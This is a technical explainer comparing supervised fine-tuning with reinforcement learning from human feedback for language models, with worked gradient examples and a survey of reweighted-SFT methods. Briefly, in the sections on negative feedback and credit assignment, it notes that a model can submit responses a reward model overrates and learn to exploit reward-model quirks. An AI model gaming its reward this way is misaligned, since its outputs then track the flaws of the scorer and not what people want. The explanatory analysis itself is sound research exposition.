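# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for open-ended human preferences: token-level loss against whole-response reward

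## How the two methods train a language model

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The pretrained model continues text well but is unreliable at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a pretrained model follows a question about the capital of France with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of material chosen for the behaviour they want.

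In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply a prompt and a response, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, something outside the model scores each finished response, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually run SFT before RL, so the practical question is mostly what RL adds after SFT, and on which tasks.

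### Tokens and the probability of a response

Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, a probability of coming next. To produce a response, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end.

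The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the actions are the responses it could write.

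A three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, and for 200 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, it is about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. The training formulas therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

### The supervised objective

Write $y^*$ for the reference response, the one that SFT tells the model to imitate. For one prompt and one reference response the loss, which training tries to make small, is

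$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. In the three-token example it is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11, or about 2.41 with natural logarithms, and most of it comes from the token with probability 0.2. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives the reference response a probability of one and every other response a probability of zero.

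Pretraining uses the same function but different data. SFT also, as Lambert notes, masks the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions. Many implementations divide the sum by the number of tokens. Each term conditions on $y^*_{<t}$, the earlier tokens of the reference, so the model never continues its own text during SFT.

### The reinforcement learning objective

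Reinforcement learning needs a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number for a complete response. The objective, which training tries to make large, is the average reward of the responses that the model itself writes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \right]$$

Here, $D$ is the set of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The formula doesn't include a reference response. If a model had only two possible responses to a prompt, one with reward 0.2 that it writes 70% of the time and one with reward 0.9 that it writes 30% of the time, the expected reward would be 0.41. Changing the probabilities to 40% and 60% would raise it to 0.62.

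Real models have too many possible responses to add up. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) put a typical vocabulary of the time at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, which makes at least $10^{40}$ candidates. Training therefore samples a few responses per prompt and estimates the average from them. The method is on-policy when the samples come from the model being trained. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so it can come from a word-counting formula, a test program or a human opinion.

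Nobody can write a formula for the reward of a summary or a piece of advice. Developers usually train a reward model instead, typically a language model modified to output a single number. They train it on many preference comparisons, which are judgments that one of two responses to the same prompt is better, so that it gives the preferred response a higher score. RL with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

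A reward model is only an approximation, and most recipes add a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the model as it stood before RL began:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty on a response grows as its probability rises above what the starting policy gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Swapping the two policies generally changes the divergence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

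In their case, $\pi_0$ was a model that had just been through SFT. The supervised objective therefore shaped the RL run twice, because RL started from this model and the penalty pulled the policy back toward it. Comparisons of "SFT against RL" very often compare SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

### What "token-level" means

It is tempting to conclude that SFT optimises tokens while RL optimises whole responses. Taken literally, this is wrong. By the product rule above, the sum in the SFT loss is exactly minus the log-probability of the whole reference response:

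$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

Ranzato and colleagues wrote out this identity in 2015 but still classed the method as word-level training. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the SFT objective as the right-hand side of the identity, which has no token index.

The supervised loss is token-level because it scores each position separately. Each term measures how much probability the model gives to the reference's next token, given the reference text before it. The model writes no text of its own during this training, so the loss doesn't score a finished response. A reward is given after the last token, and in general it does not split into a contribution from each position. Suppose the reference summary is "They pushed the meeting to Thursday". A model that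 would have begun "The meeting is now on Thursday" is penalized at the first word for preferring "The" to "They". A reader might give those two complete sentences the same score, but give a very low one to "They pushed the meeting to Tuesday", which differs from the reference only in its last word.

Jiang and colleagues set the two formulas side by side, which shows a second difference that the label leaves out. SFT averages over responses in a dataset, while RL averages over responses from the current policy. Switching from SFT to RL therefore changes both what scores the responses and where the responses come from, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which change produced the improvement.

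Researchers in reinforcement learning also use "token-level" and "sequence-level" for variants of RL algorithms, which has little to do with the contrast between SFT and RL. These variants differ in how they correct for outdated samples. For efficiency, developers sample a large batch of responses and update the model several times on it, so by the later updates the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. An importance ratio, the probability of the text under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one, corrects for this. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, computes a separate ratio for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, compute one ratio for the whole response, normalised for its length, reasoning that a method that rewards whole responses should also apply the correction to whole responses.

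A few months later, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the same team at Alibaba, defended the per-token version as a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective, valid while the two policies stay close. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, the true product is 1.105 and the approximation, which adds the small deviations to 1, gives 1.100. With ratios of 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. This compounding also makes the exact ratio hard to use. On long outputs it can span several orders of magnitude, so that a handful of samples dominate the estimate (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026).

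Throughout this dispute, the reward is one number for a complete response. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward relative to the average reward for its prompt. A "token-level" RL algorithm in this sense still learns from a sequence-level reward.

### Open-ended and fixed-answer tasks

How much this matters depends on the task. Reading the total off an invoice is a fixed-answer task, because one number is right and a program can check it by comparing strings. Writing a short video script from a brief is an open-ended task. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write such scripts, lists three properties of open-ended tasks: no automatic check of overall quality exists, the output must meet several requirements at once, and each request has many valid responses. A script can cover every element of the brief and still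 have characters who behave inconsistently from one scene to the next. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that an open-ended output can satisfy some parts of a request and miss others, which a verdict of right or wrong would hide.

These properties do not always occur together. A programming exercise has many correct solutions, but running the tests shows whether a given one works. Still, much of ordinary use is open-ended. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 56.4%, citing a 2025 usage study by Chatterji and colleagues, and counts creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanations as open-ended.

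An SFT dataset pairs each prompt with one response for both kinds of task. That response is the correct answer for the invoice, but only one of a vast number of acceptable drafts for the script. The loss does not account for this difference.

### The complaint against supervised fine-tuning

In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues, dissatisfied with word-by-word training, used RL to train small recurrent networks to summarise text, translate and caption images, with BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards. Both metrics count the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, so the reward depended on the whole output but still measured its resemblance to one human version. Learning from human preferences developed separately, in work on simulated environments such as Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this approach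 to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations or summaries, fitted a reward model to the choices, and ran RL against it with a KL penalty. A year later Stiennon and colleagues applied a similar method to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts.

Their paper opens with the case against SFT in the form that later work has mostly repeated. Training maximises the likelihood of human-written text, while what people want is output that they judge to be good, and the paper names three causes of the gap:

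1. The likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different word from a set of synonyms.
2. The objective pushes the model to put probability on every human demonstration in the data, including the poor ones.
3. The model trains on text that people wrote but at the time of use continues text that it wrote itself, and this shift can make its output worse.

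Stiennon and colleagues offered these hypotheses as motivation, and concluded only that optimising for quality "may be a principled approach" to the problems. Their experiments compared finished systems, and people preferred the summaries from the models trained with human feedback. Such a comparison cannot show which of the three causes produced that preference, or how much each contributed.

After ChatGPT's release, many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, even though ChatGPT's developers had credited it. Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase at the time (instruction tuning is another name for SFT on prompts and answers), but thinks the evidence since then has refuted it. Current recipes still use both methods and alternate between them. Several recent models go through general SFT, then split into specialists that receive more SFT and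 extensive RL. What the specialists have learned is then transferred to a single model.

The three claims also call for different remedies. A developer who can recognise poor demonstrations can delete them before training, without RL. Training on the model's own text would address the shift between training and use, and the loss could still score each token against a reference. Only the third problem, that the loss does not account for how much an error matters, comes from the scoring rule itself, and it would remain even with flawless data.

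## What one update does under each method

Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest, and moves the model's parameters a short way along it. Both SFT and RL build this direction from the gradients of the log-probabilities of responses. They differ in which responses they use and in the number that multiplies each response's gradient.

### The supervised gradient

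The SFT loss for one prompt is $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, so training follows

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The effect is easiest to see at the model's last layer. There the model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The log-probability of token $i$ is then $z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and differentiating gives

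$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k = i] - p_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The update pushes the reference token's logit up by one minus its probability, and pushes every other logit down by that token's own probability. A reference token with probability 0.2 gets a push of 0.8, and one with probability 0.9 gets only 0.1. The quality of the other tokens does not enter the formula.

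### The policy gradient

For one prompt the expected reward is $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so $\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can compute a sum over all responses, but the chain rule gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum into an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

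The software can now estimate the gradient. It samples a few responses, scores them, and multiplies each one's log-probability gradient by its score.

If every reward is positive, this estimate pushes up every sampled response, including the bad ones, and relies on the good ones getting a larger push. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its average, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi] = \sum_y \nabla \pi = \nabla 1 = 0$. The multiplier $r - b$ is called the advantage. A natural baseline is the average reward for the prompt. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice minimises the mean square of the advantage.

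### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and each complete answer is a single choice with its own logit. A is poor, B and C are equally good, and the dataset happens to contain C.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | SFT push | Expected policy-gradient push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.192 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.144 |
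| C (reference) | 0.1 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.048 |

The SFT column follows from the softmax formula. In the last column, the push on each logit, averaged over samples, is $p_k (r_k - J)$, where $J$ is the expected reward. Here $J = 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.52$, so A gets $0.6 \times (0.2 - 0.52) = -0.192$, B gets $0.3 \times 0.48$ and C gets $0.1 \times 0.48$.

SFT pushes B down even though B is as good as C. The policy gradient raises both, but it raises B three times as fast because the model samples B three times as often. It therefore widens the gap between two equally good answers, which can reduce diversity over a long training run.

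The supervised step is larger. Adding each column to the logits once raises the expected reward from 0.52 to 0.67 under SFT and to 0.58 under the policy gradient. SFT gets C directly from the dataset, while the policy gradient depends on the model writing C, which it does one time in ten. The benefit of SFT depends on the reference. If the reference had been A, the supervised step would have lowered the expected reward to about 0.41, while the policy-gradient update would have stayed the same.

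The last column is also an average, so the policy gradient raises B reliably only over many samples. If the model draws C, the advantage is 0.48 and the push is 0.48 times the SFT column, which lowers B. If it draws A, the advantage is −0.32 and the pushes on A, B and C are −0.128, +0.096 and +0.032.

A real model assigns logits to tokens, and all responses share the same parameters. Training on C can therefore also raise the probability of B, for example if the two begin with the same words. The example leaves this out, so it overstates the harm to answers that resemble the reference.

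### Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

The two gradients are close enough in form that one can be written as a case of the other. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe SFT as a policy gradient whose samples come from a fixed dataset and whose advantage is always 1. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, go further and rewrite it as an average over the model's own responses:

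$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, m(y)\, \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\right]$$

The formula omits the prompt $x$, and the reward $m(y)$ is 1 if the response reproduces the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. It is a policy gradient that weights each match by $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. In the example, the model draws C one time in ten and the weight multiplies each of those draws by ten, so the average push matches the SFT column. Without the weight, the average push would be −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09.

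Wu and colleagues attribute much of SFT's poor generalisation to the weight, which becomes enormous when the model finds the reference improbable. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity in *GFT* and describe a "gradient explosion". This explanation is doubtful if taken literally, because SFT reads the reference from the dataset instead of sampling it, so the software never divides by a tiny probability. For a 200-token response with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-20}$, the weight is about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$, but it exactly cancels the chance of drawing that response. The gradient on any single logit never exceeds 1 in size. The identity does show that SFT puts far more emphasis than RL with the same exact-match reward on references the model would rarely have written. This emphasis helps if those references contain something the model has yet to learn, but hurts if they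 are quirks of one writer.

The exact-match reward matters more for open-ended tasks. It gives B and A the same score, zero.

### The lower bound and its conditions

A second link between the methods starts from curated data. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the data, whether a group of people or another model. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the expected reward as an average over $\mu$ and apply the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$, an old device in RL, to the ratio of the two policies:

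$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, r(y) \right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\, r(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\right] + \text{constant}$$

If a curator keeps the good responses ($r = 1$) and discards the rest ($r = 0$), the average on the right is proportional to the mean log-probability of the kept responses. That is the SFT objective, so SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

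The bound requires that rewards never be negative, because a negative factor would reverse the inequality. The data must be a sample from $\mu$, filtered by the same reward that $J$ measures. If the reward has several grades, training must weight or sample the responses in proportion to their grade. Qin and Springenberg also require that $\mu$ can produce every response the model can write. Breaking this last condition only makes the bound looser, because with non-negative rewards the missing responses could only add to $J$.

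The bound can be too loose to be useful, because its two sides are equal only where $\pi_\theta$ and $\mu$ agree. Qin and Springenberg assume that training starts from a model that matches $\mu$, so the bound starts tight and loosens as the model moves away. Training on human-written data usually doesn't start from such a model. With one reference per prompt and an exact-match reward, the bound is $\pi_\theta(y^*) \geq 1 + \log \pi_\theta(y^*)$. At a probability of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.895. At 0.1 it is −1.30, and for the 200-token response it is about −44. These negative values are uninformative because the reward cannot fall below zero. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, restate the bound without the constant. That version holds for any policy, because the expected reward is never negative and a log-probability is never positive.

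Raising a lower bound also doesn't always lead to the best policy. Qin and Springenberg show this with a choice between two levers, where the left lever pays out half the time and the right lever always does. A data policy that picks at random gets twice as many successes from the right lever, so SFT on all the successes learns to pull right two-thirds of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, which is better than the random policy's 3/4 but below the 1 it would get by always pulling right. SFT falls short because filtering removed the left lever's failures, which were the evidence against pulling it.

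For open-ended tasks, the reward in the bound depends only on whether a response passed the filter, so an excellent summary and one that barely passed get the same reward unless someone grades them.

### Repairs to the supervised loss

Several papers take this view as a diagnosis and change the weight on each example or token. Dynamic fine-tuning, from Wu and colleagues, multiplies each token's loss by that token's own probability:

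$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \text{sg}\left[\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right] \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here sg, for "stop-gradient", means the software treats the bracket as a fixed number. The push on a reference token with probability $p$ shrinks from $1 - p$ to $p(1 - p)$. At $p = 0.01$ it drops from 0.99 to about 0.01, while at $p = 0.9$ it drops only from 0.1 to 0.09. Since $p \nabla \log p = \nabla p$, the update raises the sum of the reference tokens' probabilities, which is the expected number of tokens the model would guess right given the text before each one. The weight depends on the model's confidence in a token, not on how much the token matters to a reader.

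Dynamic fine-tuning works well on mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score over five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning. But the identity applies to whole responses, so the weight that cancels $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole response. When the team used that weight, the average was 15.75%, about the same as before training, because the probabilities are so small that almost no signal remains. The derivation therefore does not explain why the per-token version succeeds. Dynamic fine-tuning is also poorly suited to teaching facts the model lacks, because it gives little weight to improbable tokens. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning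 lowered it to 30.1%.

Importance-weighted SFT follows from the lower bound. Qin and Springenberg maximise

$$J_{\text{iw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \in D^+}\left[ \frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)} \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

where $D^+$ is the filtered data and $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model being trained. As $q$ approaches the current policy the bound becomes tight, but the weights grow more erratic, so the method clips them. In the lever example, the weights shift toward the right lever as the model comes to prefer it, until the model always pulls right. The same feedback could concentrate a model on one of several good answers.

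The team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. It scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. The AIME has 30 problems, so the first gain is three problems. The traces came from Google's Gemini. The researchers could not obtain its probabilities, so they used the starting model in place of $\mu$, and the weights they computed only loosely match those in the derivation.

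Zhu, Su and colleagues found that dynamic fine-tuning drifts a long way from the starting model, and added a penalty to hold it back. Their anchored SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = L_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The order of the two policies is the reverse of the usual RLHF penalty. It penalises the model most for giving up on tokens that the starting model considered likely.

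On multiple-choice medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.4% before training. Training on 10,000 examples raised the average to about 33.4% with SFT and 42.0% with anchored SFT. Dynamic fine-tuning, which uses the reweighting without the penalty, lowered it to 29.2% in one of the paper's tables and 26.0% in another. SFT with the penalty but without the reweighting gave 31.0%, so the gain came from combining the two. The RL algorithm GRPO averaged 32.5%. Its variant DAPO reached 42.3% but took 21.6 hours to train, against 0.65 hours for anchored SFT.

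Online self-weighted fine-tuning uses the model's own responses, though only to set the size of the step. For each prompt, Wen and colleagues let the model try a few times, check the answers, and compute the share $\hat{p}(x)$ that are correct. The loss is

$$L_{\text{OSW}} = -\big(1 - \hat{p}(x)\big) \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The weight is the advantage a correct response would have in RL with the success rate as baseline, so the model learns most from prompts it fails and nothing from those it always solves. With two attempts per prompt, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with this weight scored 79.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 76.4% for SFT and 71.4% for GRPO. At 0.6 billion parameters, however, GRPO led by 36.2% to 24.2%. The paper's derivation is, in its words, "not an algebraic identity", because it replaces the model's own correct answers with the reference and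 drops the incorrect ones.

None of these changes would stop SFT from pushing B down. With C as the only reference, dynamic fine-tuning weighted by the whole answer gives pushes of −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09, and the importance and success-rate weights also rescale the whole SFT column by a single number. The anchoring penalty is zero at the first step and later only slows B's decline. These changes affect how strongly the model imitates the reference, but they still give it no credit for an equally good answer.

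The experiments also show little about human preferences. Most use mathematics, with some code and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the result. Wu and colleagues trained on highly rated responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored chat answers, but tested the models on code. Wen and colleagues say they have not validated their method for open-ended generation.

Proximal SFT is a partial exception, since Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested it on human-value alignment as well as mathematics. It stops training on a token once the token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, typically 20% or 28%, above its value in a recent copy of the model. Training on mathematics with ordinary SFT cut a Qwen2.5-7B model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 73.9% to 54.4%. Proximal SFT left it at 73.0%, with an average mathematics score one point lower.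 Limiting the size of the update can evidently protect behaviour that the training data do not cover.

### Does the model need negative feedback?

SFT gives the model only positive examples. Other responses, such as A and B in the example, still lose probability, but in proportion to how likely they were, regardless of how good they are. In reinforcement learning, a negative advantage lowers the probability of a particular response because it scored badly. The lost probability goes to all the other responses in proportion to their current probability, and some of those may be just as bad.

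Yoav Goldberg (2023) gave a learning-theory argument for such feedback. A learner who sees only demonstrations can be left with a wrong hypothesis if a hostile or careless demonstrator omits the examples that would rule it out. For example, if every summary in a dataset happens to have three sentences, the learner cannot tell whether that length is required. A learner who can write a five-sentence summary and ask whether it is acceptable can find out, even from a hostile teacher, as long as the teacher answers truthfully. Goldberg considers this part of the reason for RL, but puts more weight on a separate argument about questions whose answers the model does not know.

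The argument combines scoring the model's own responses with giving some of them a negative weight. Scoring the model's own responses seems to matter more, based on the algebra. For a reward that is either right or wrong, Wen and colleagues split the policy gradient into a part from correct responses, with advantage $1 - p$, and a part from incorrect ones, with advantage $-p$, where $p$ is the success rate. Because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over all responses, the two parts point in the same direction on average. Correct responses contribute a fraction $1 - p$ of the total, and incorrect ones contribute the remaining $p$. Discarding the incorrect responses would therefore make the average update for a prompt smaller without changing its direction, as long as the model keeps generating fresh responses.

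In the lever example, one round of filtering leaves the model pulling right with odds of two to one. If the model then generates new data and a curator filters it, the odds become four to one, and another round makes them eight to one. The expected reward climbs from 0.83 to 0.90 and then 0.94. The model never trains on a failure, though the curator had to recognise failures to remove them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly says that without negative examples the policy stays close to its data, which restricts progress until someone samples again. Removing negative examples also avoids the risk that training on stale ones will wreck the model. The log-probability of a response has no lower limit, so an objective that rewards lowering it has no upper limit.

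Experiments have not established how much the negative half adds. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 mathematics questions four times each. SFT on only the correct answers gave an average score of 24.0%. DPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, also used the incorrect answers and scored 23.2%. GRPO reached 32.0%, but it also drew fresh responses throughout training, so its lead cannot be attributed to negative advantages. Dynamic fine-tuning scored highest, at 35.4%, using only the correct answers.

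Gan and colleagues come closer to a test. Their group fine-tuning method scores eight responses to each prompt (one from the dataset, three from a stronger model and four from the model itself) and gives those below the group's average a negative advantage. On the MATH benchmark, the same small Qwen model scored 70.5% with this method, 60.7% with SFT and 66.0% with GRPO. Adding the stronger model's responses to ordinary SFT made almost no difference (60.4%), so extra demonstrations alone don't explain the gain. But removing the group scoring also removes the model's own correct responses from training, so their effect can't be separated from that of the negative advantages.

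RL gives the model feedback only on responses it happens to write. If all the responses to a prompt fail, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. When Wen and colleagues allowed their smallest model two attempts per training prompt, the GRPO version solved none of the AIME 2024 or 2025 problems in 16 tries each. The self-weighted version, which always had a reference solution to imitate, solved two of the 2024 problems (6.7%) and three of the 2025 problems (10.0%). These counts are small, but a demonstration can clearly supply a response that the model would almost never have found by itself.

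For open-ended work, the hardest assumption to meet is that the feedback is always correct. A program that checks a numerical answer comes close to meeting it. A reward model only estimates how good a piece of advice is, and a model that can submit any response for scoring will sometimes submit a bad one that the reward model overrates.

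## How errors of unequal importance are weighted

Stiennon and colleagues' first complaint about likelihood training was that it treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike, a claim that can be checked on a single short sentence.

### Equal weight for every position

The SFT loss gives every reference token the same weight, whether it is part of a city's name or a stock adjective. Some tokens add more to the loss than others only because the model assigns them a lower probability.

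Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and the reference begins "Paris, a large city". The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2. For the adjective, it gives "large" 0.2 and splits the rest evenly among four synonyms. If each word is one token, the loss is 0.223 at "Paris" and 1.609 at "large". The harmless word choice therefore adds about seven times as much loss as a one-in-five risk of naming the wrong city. The softmax gradient pushes up the logit of "Paris" with magnitude 0.2 and the logit of "large" with magnitude 0.8.

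Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that SFT corrects the model just as strongly for preferring an equally good wording as for lacking something it could learn from the reference.

Equal weighting does less harm when there are many references. If writers use the five adjectives equally often, the updates for the adjectives cancel out, while every "Paris" moves the model in the same direction. The model then gives "Paris" a probability close to 1 and the five adjectives similar probabilities, which is what a reader would want. Equal weighting does the most harm when there are few references, or when the model cannot fit everything in them, because the tokens with the highest loss then dominate the update.

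### What a reward does with the same sentence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the sentence itself and receives a reward of 1 for Paris and 0 for Lyon, whatever the adjective. The expected reward is 0.8. With that as the baseline, the advantage is 0.2 for a Paris sentence and −0.8 for a Lyon sentence. Every token in a sentence receives that sentence's advantage.

| Update | Push on "Paris" | Push on "large" |
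|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| RL, sample "Paris, a large city" | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| RL, sample "Lyon, a large city" | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| RL, average over all samples | +0.16 | 0 |

In a single Paris sample, RL, like SFT, moves the adjective four times as far as the city. The two methods differ only when the updates are averaged over many samples. The reward does not depend on the adjective, so "large" appears at the same rate in good and bad sentences, and the pushes on it cancel. The average push on "Paris" is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Working out which parts of a response earned its reward is called credit assignment, and here averaging does it without anyone having to mark the important word.

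Whole-response reward gives a noisy training signal. The push on "large" varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.16, as big as the average push on "Paris". Averaging 100 samples reduces this to 0.016. In a 200-token response with 199 positions like "large", the noise from one sample, combined over those positions as the root of the summed squares, is about 2.3, or 14 times the average push on "Paris".

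The model also learns from only one number per response. With these odds, a reward of 1 or 0 carries about 0.72 bits, whereas a reference supplies a target token at every position. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the instability of RLHF to this single score, which doesn't show which parts of a long response deserve credit and makes the gradients vary widely.

The cancellation also depends on the reward being the same whichever adjective is used. If a reward model scores "vast" slightly higher than "large", the same averaging that trains the language model to write "Paris" will train it to write "vast".

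### Could annotators mark the bad words?

In 2020, soon after the summarisation paper appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that if the trouble lies in a few identifiable words, people could point to them. A comment under *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a forum discussion of the paper, separates two of the paper's ideas. One is to learn a reward model from human comparisons. The other is to use RL to turn that model's score for a whole sample into changes at individual tokens. The results looked good overall, but nostalgebraist could not tell how much each idea had contributed.

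In the fuller version of the argument, RL makes most sense if people cannot judge quality token by token. If they can, a developer can have them highlight good and bad tokens, then train the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. For example, someone who reads "Paris, the capital of Canada" wants "Canada" to become less probable at that point. Highlighting that word is more direct than collecting a verdict on the whole text, training a reward model to reproduce the verdict, and then using RL to identify "Canada" as the error.

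The paper's other two complaints about supervised training were low-quality data and the shift between training and use, and nostalgebraist didn't think either called for RL specifically. Low-quality data are a problem for preference comparisons too, and any method that trains on the model's own samples can address the shift. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had also produced strikingly good text after likelihood training alone, so good text evidently did not always require RL. As a comparison, nostalgebraist wanted to see supervised training on the same Reddit summaries with human annotations added.

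One reader replied that the proposal still needed some way of turning marks into a training signal, and that it looked like the paper's method with a horizon of one token. The horizon is the number of steps over which an RL method must spread credit. nostalgebraist agreed that some versions would amount to RL with a horizon of one and a KL penalty, but saw a difference in where the rewards occur. The paper's method gives a reward only at the end of a response, so a one-token horizon would leave every token but the last untrained, whereas marks supply a reward at each position.

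Other replies tried to explain why the RL had worked. The writer Gwern had tried OpenAI's earlier version on music and found it unstable. Gwern suspected that the reward model had missed the subtler qualities of the pieces, which larger models might learn from the same number of labels. Another reader credited both larger models and better labels. Under both explanations, the improvement came from the reward model, which fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that the RL step deserved less of the credit.

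A later method from machine translation is close to the proposal. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) fine-tunes a model on translations in which people have marked the spans that contain errors. Tokens outside these spans get a weight of zero or more. For the errors, it uses an "unlikelihood" loss, $-\log(1 - p)$, which falls as the probability $p$ of the error falls. This loss cannot go below zero, so it avoids the problem with simply reversing the sign of the SFT loss, which would let the loss fall without limit.

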